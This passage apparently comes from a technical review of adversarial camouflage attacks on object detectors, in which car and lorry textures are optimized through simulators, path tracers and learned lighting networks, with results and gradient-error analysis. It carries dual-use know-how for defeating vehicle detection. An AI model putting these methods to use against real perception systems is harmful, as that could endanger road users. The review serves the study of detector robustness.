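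Phute and colleagues attacked the detector DETR with two standard methods. With no effective limit on the texture change, both reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. Mean average precision across object classes fell from 100% to 14.3% with one and 15.8% with the other. (Their text gives 6.9%, which doesn't match their table.) With changes limited to about a fifth of the range, accuracy fell only to 33%. They didn't compare these results with a texture optimized in Mitsuba alone, so the benefit of using Unreal's images is unknown.

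The follow-up, *ALLUDE*, instead computes the loss on Mitsuba's image and sends the finished texture to Unreal Engine, according to its supplement. The gradient therefore matches the image used for the loss, but Unreal's rain and fog can't influence the optimization unless the Mitsuba scene reproduces them. The attack lowered the target object's average precision below 0.5 in 40 of 86 combinations of object, weather, camera movement, detector and attack method. It succeeded in all eight tests on traffic lights and in none of the ten on fire hydrants.

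A further test in *ALLUDE* shows the limits of realistic light. The researchers optimized a car texture against DETR from one fixed, elevated viewpoint at noon. It reduced average precision to zero in all nine weather conditions from that viewpoint. The table gives DETR's average precision at noon from other viewpoints:

| Texture | Fixed front view | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
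| Random noise | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Once the camera moved, the texture optimized through the path tracer worked no better than random noise. RAUCA's texture did better, even though RAUCA had optimized it against a different detector, YOLOv3, with a much simpler renderer. But RAUCA had used many viewpoints. For a moving camera, averaging over views seems to matter more than tracing light accurately in a single view.

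*Tex3D* uses nvdiffrast both to render the object and to compute the gradient, then inserts the rendered image into MuJoCo's view of the scene. The researchers treat this as equivalent to applying the texture in MuJoCo, which is true only to the extent that the two renderers light the object alike.

### Networks that imitate the simulator's light

An attacker can also train a network to predict how the simulator would light a new texture. Because the network is differentiable, it can provide both the image and the gradient.

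In DTA, Suryanto and colleagues trained a network to predict how a car would look in a different colour. They placed the car at 75 locations in the CARLA simulator, rendered it from eight angles at each, and repainted it in 50 plain colours. The network receives an image of the car in one colour and outputs four maps, which the program combines with the new colour by adding, subtracting and multiplying at each pixel. Because the network never receives the new colour, it has to learn how the scene affects any paint instead of memorizing particular colours.

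The attack replaces the plain colour with a small repeated pattern. The program shifts, scales and rotates the pattern to match the camera angle but doesn't wrap it around the car's shape. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be inaccurate on complex shapes, and vary the projection at random to compensate.

In CARLA, DTA lowered EfficientDet-D0's average precision from 0.98 to 0.34, while Wu and colleagues' genetic search lowered it to 0.46 and a random pattern lowered it to 0.62. YOLOv4's average precision was 0.76 under DTA, 0.77 under the genetic search and 0.89 under the random pattern. White-box gradients therefore helped a lot against EfficientDet-D0 but hardly at all against YOLOv4. On a 3D-printed model car, DTA lowered average precision from 0.94 to 0.34 for EfficientDet-D0 and from 0.96 to 0.61 for YOLOv4.

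RAUCA fixes the projection problem by letting Neural Mesh Renderer place the texture. A network then examines CARLA's image of the same car in white and produces two maps, $A$ and $B$. If $R$ is the plain render, the realistic image is

$$I = A\,R + B$$

Multiplying the paint's colour by a factor can represent a shadow, and adding light to it can represent a highlight or fog.

Zhou and colleagues optimized four textures, with and without the network and with one or 16 weather conditions, and tested them in CARLA. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, which was 0.70 for normal paint and 0.62 for random noise:

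| Images used in the optimization | Neural Mesh Renderer alone | With learned light |
|---|---|---|
| One weather condition | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 weather conditions | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Without the learned light, the optimized textures did about as well as random noise, and adding more weather made them slightly worse. This is some of the best evidence that realistic light helps an attack, because the car, detector and loss stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a car with fixed lighting looks out of place against a dark or foggy background, which misdirects the optimization. However, the network also imitates fog and the simulator's conversion of light to pixel values, so the gain isn't due to light transport alone.

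They also attached printed textures to 1:12 model cars and photographed them in different light and in artificial fog. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.77 for normal paint, 0.49 for FCA, 0.23 for ACTIVE and 0.20 for RAUCA. ACTIVE and RAUCA performed equally well at noon, but RAUCA was clearly better at night, when average precision was 0.14 for RAUCA and 0.24 for ACTIVE. For the later version of RAUCA, Zhou and colleagues also changed the simulated surface from car paint to a sticker material, to match the stickers on the real model.

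*CNCA* (2024) follows the same plan with PyTorch3D as the plain renderer.

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, apply the idea to a lorry in Unreal Engine 5. A differentiable renderer first draws the textured bodywork. A network then turns this plain render into a realistic one, using Unreal's depth map and its image of the same lorry in uniform grey. Dimitriu and colleagues say that RAUCA, by contrast, infers the light from the background. But RAUCA's network receives an image of the car itself, so the two methods' inputs are more alike than that description suggests.

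TACO's texture lowered YOLOv8's average precision from 0.73 to 0.01, while random noise lowered it only to 0.67. The texture also lowered the average precision of DETR, which wasn't used in the optimization, from 0.64 to 0.26. The paper describes these as results on unseen scenes, but states in one place that the optimization used the 8,000 test samples. It doesn't specify whether the final test images came from Unreal Engine or from the network, and it includes no physical test.

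### How errors in learned light reach the gradient

In RAUCA, the derivative of the realistic image with respect to the plain render is the map $A$. An error in $A$ therefore changes the gradient directly, and it can do so even if the image looks right. An error in $B$ affects the gradient only indirectly, by giving the victim network an incorrect image.

The spot on the car door shaded by the wing mirror receives a fifth of the full light, so the correct values are $A = 0.2$ and $B = 0$. Paint with a reflectance of 0.5 then has a brightness of 0.1. If the network outputs $A = 0.1$ and $B = 0.05$ instead, the predicted brightness is still 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.1, but the gradient is half what it should be. The brightness is wrong only for other colours. For a reflectance of 0.1, the true brightness is 0.02 and the prediction is 0.06.

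The training colours therefore have to vary enough to determine $A$ and $B$ separately. Even then, a small image error can come with a large gradient error. If the prediction is too high by $e$ for one colour and too low by $e$ for another, and the colours differ by $\Delta$, then $A$ is wrong by $2e/\Delta$. RAUCA's average error on the car was between 5 and 7 brightness levels, presumably out of 255, or roughly 0.02. For colours 0.4 apart, errors of that size could shift $A$ by 0.1, which would change the gradient by 10% in full light, where $A$ is 1, but by 50% in the shadow.

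DTA reports a mean squared error of 0.00068, or a typical error of about 0.026. But Suryanto and colleagues measured it on plain colours, so it doesn't include errors in projecting a pattern.

TACO's gradient is harder to check because the texture itself passes through the second network. The network's output at one pixel can depend on neighbouring pixels in ways that Unreal's image doesn't. The optimizer may also find a texture that fools the detector only because the network draws it wrongly. Dimitriu and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network on 3,250 varied textures from a set of 4,000, half of which are random noise. They report a structural similarity of 0.9989 to Unreal's images, where 1 is a perfect match. But they measured image error after pasting the lorry into Unreal's own background. If the similarity score also covers the whole image, it understates the error on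 the lorry.

None of these networks can learn an effect that the simulator doesn't render. They also predict only the car's pixels and take the surroundings from an image of the car with different paint, so they leave out any coloured light that the new pattern would reflect onto the road.

### Better light inside a fast renderer

Lou and colleagues build the light into the differentiable renderer. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs reconstructed from photographs. The standard version stores colour and light together, so the apparent paint changes with the viewing angle, which destabilizes the attack. Lou and colleagues instead store each blob's own colour, roughness, metallic quality and surface direction. They compute direct light from an image of the surroundings and represent bounced light with smooth patterns over the sphere of directions.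 A visibility term accounts for objects that block the light.

Liu and colleagues' renderer takes lighting as an input and blurs triangle edges as Soft Rasterizer does. Their attack changes only the texture, whose gradient has no boundary term. The blur therefore makes the image less accurate without supplying anything the texture gradient lacks, although Liu and colleagues argue that abrupt edges would disrupt the gradients the attack needs.

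### Where each method gets its image and gradient

The table compares the methods by the image the victim network receives during optimization, the source of the gradient, and the main thing each leaves out:

| Method | Image of the attacked object | Gradient | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| redner demonstration, by Li | redner | redner, including moving edges | Fog and motion blur; tests on other views |
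| REVAMP, by Hull and colleagues | Mitsuba | Mitsuba | Measured success rates |
| Trailer patches, by Nder and Hedna | Mitsuba | Mitsuba | Any physical test |
| PAV-Camou | PyTorch3D, with CARLA around it | PyTorch3D | Realistic light on the pattern |
| UNDREAM, by Phute and colleagues | Unreal Engine | Unreal's pixel gradients passed through Mitsuba | A gradient that exactly matches the image |
| *ALLUDE* | Mitsuba | Mitsuba | Unreal's weather during optimization |
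| *Tex3D* | nvdiffrast, with MuJoCo around it | nvdiffrast | Shadows and bounced light, unless the user adds them |
| DTA, by Suryanto and colleagues | Network trained on CARLA | The same network | Accurate wrapping of the pattern |
| RAUCA, by Zhou and colleagues | Neural Mesh Renderer, corrected by a network | Neural Mesh Renderer, scaled by the network's map | The pattern's effect on its surroundings |
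| TACO, by Dimitriu and colleagues | Network trained on Unreal Engine 5 | The network and a differentiable renderer | A clear test outside the network |
| Gaussian splatting, by Lou and colleagues | Blobs with modelled light | The same renderer | Full simulation of bounced light |

Every method in the table except redner's demonstration changes only the surface pattern. Realistic light has therefore rarely been tested in attacks on shape or pose, where a path tracer's treatment of moving shadows would matter most.
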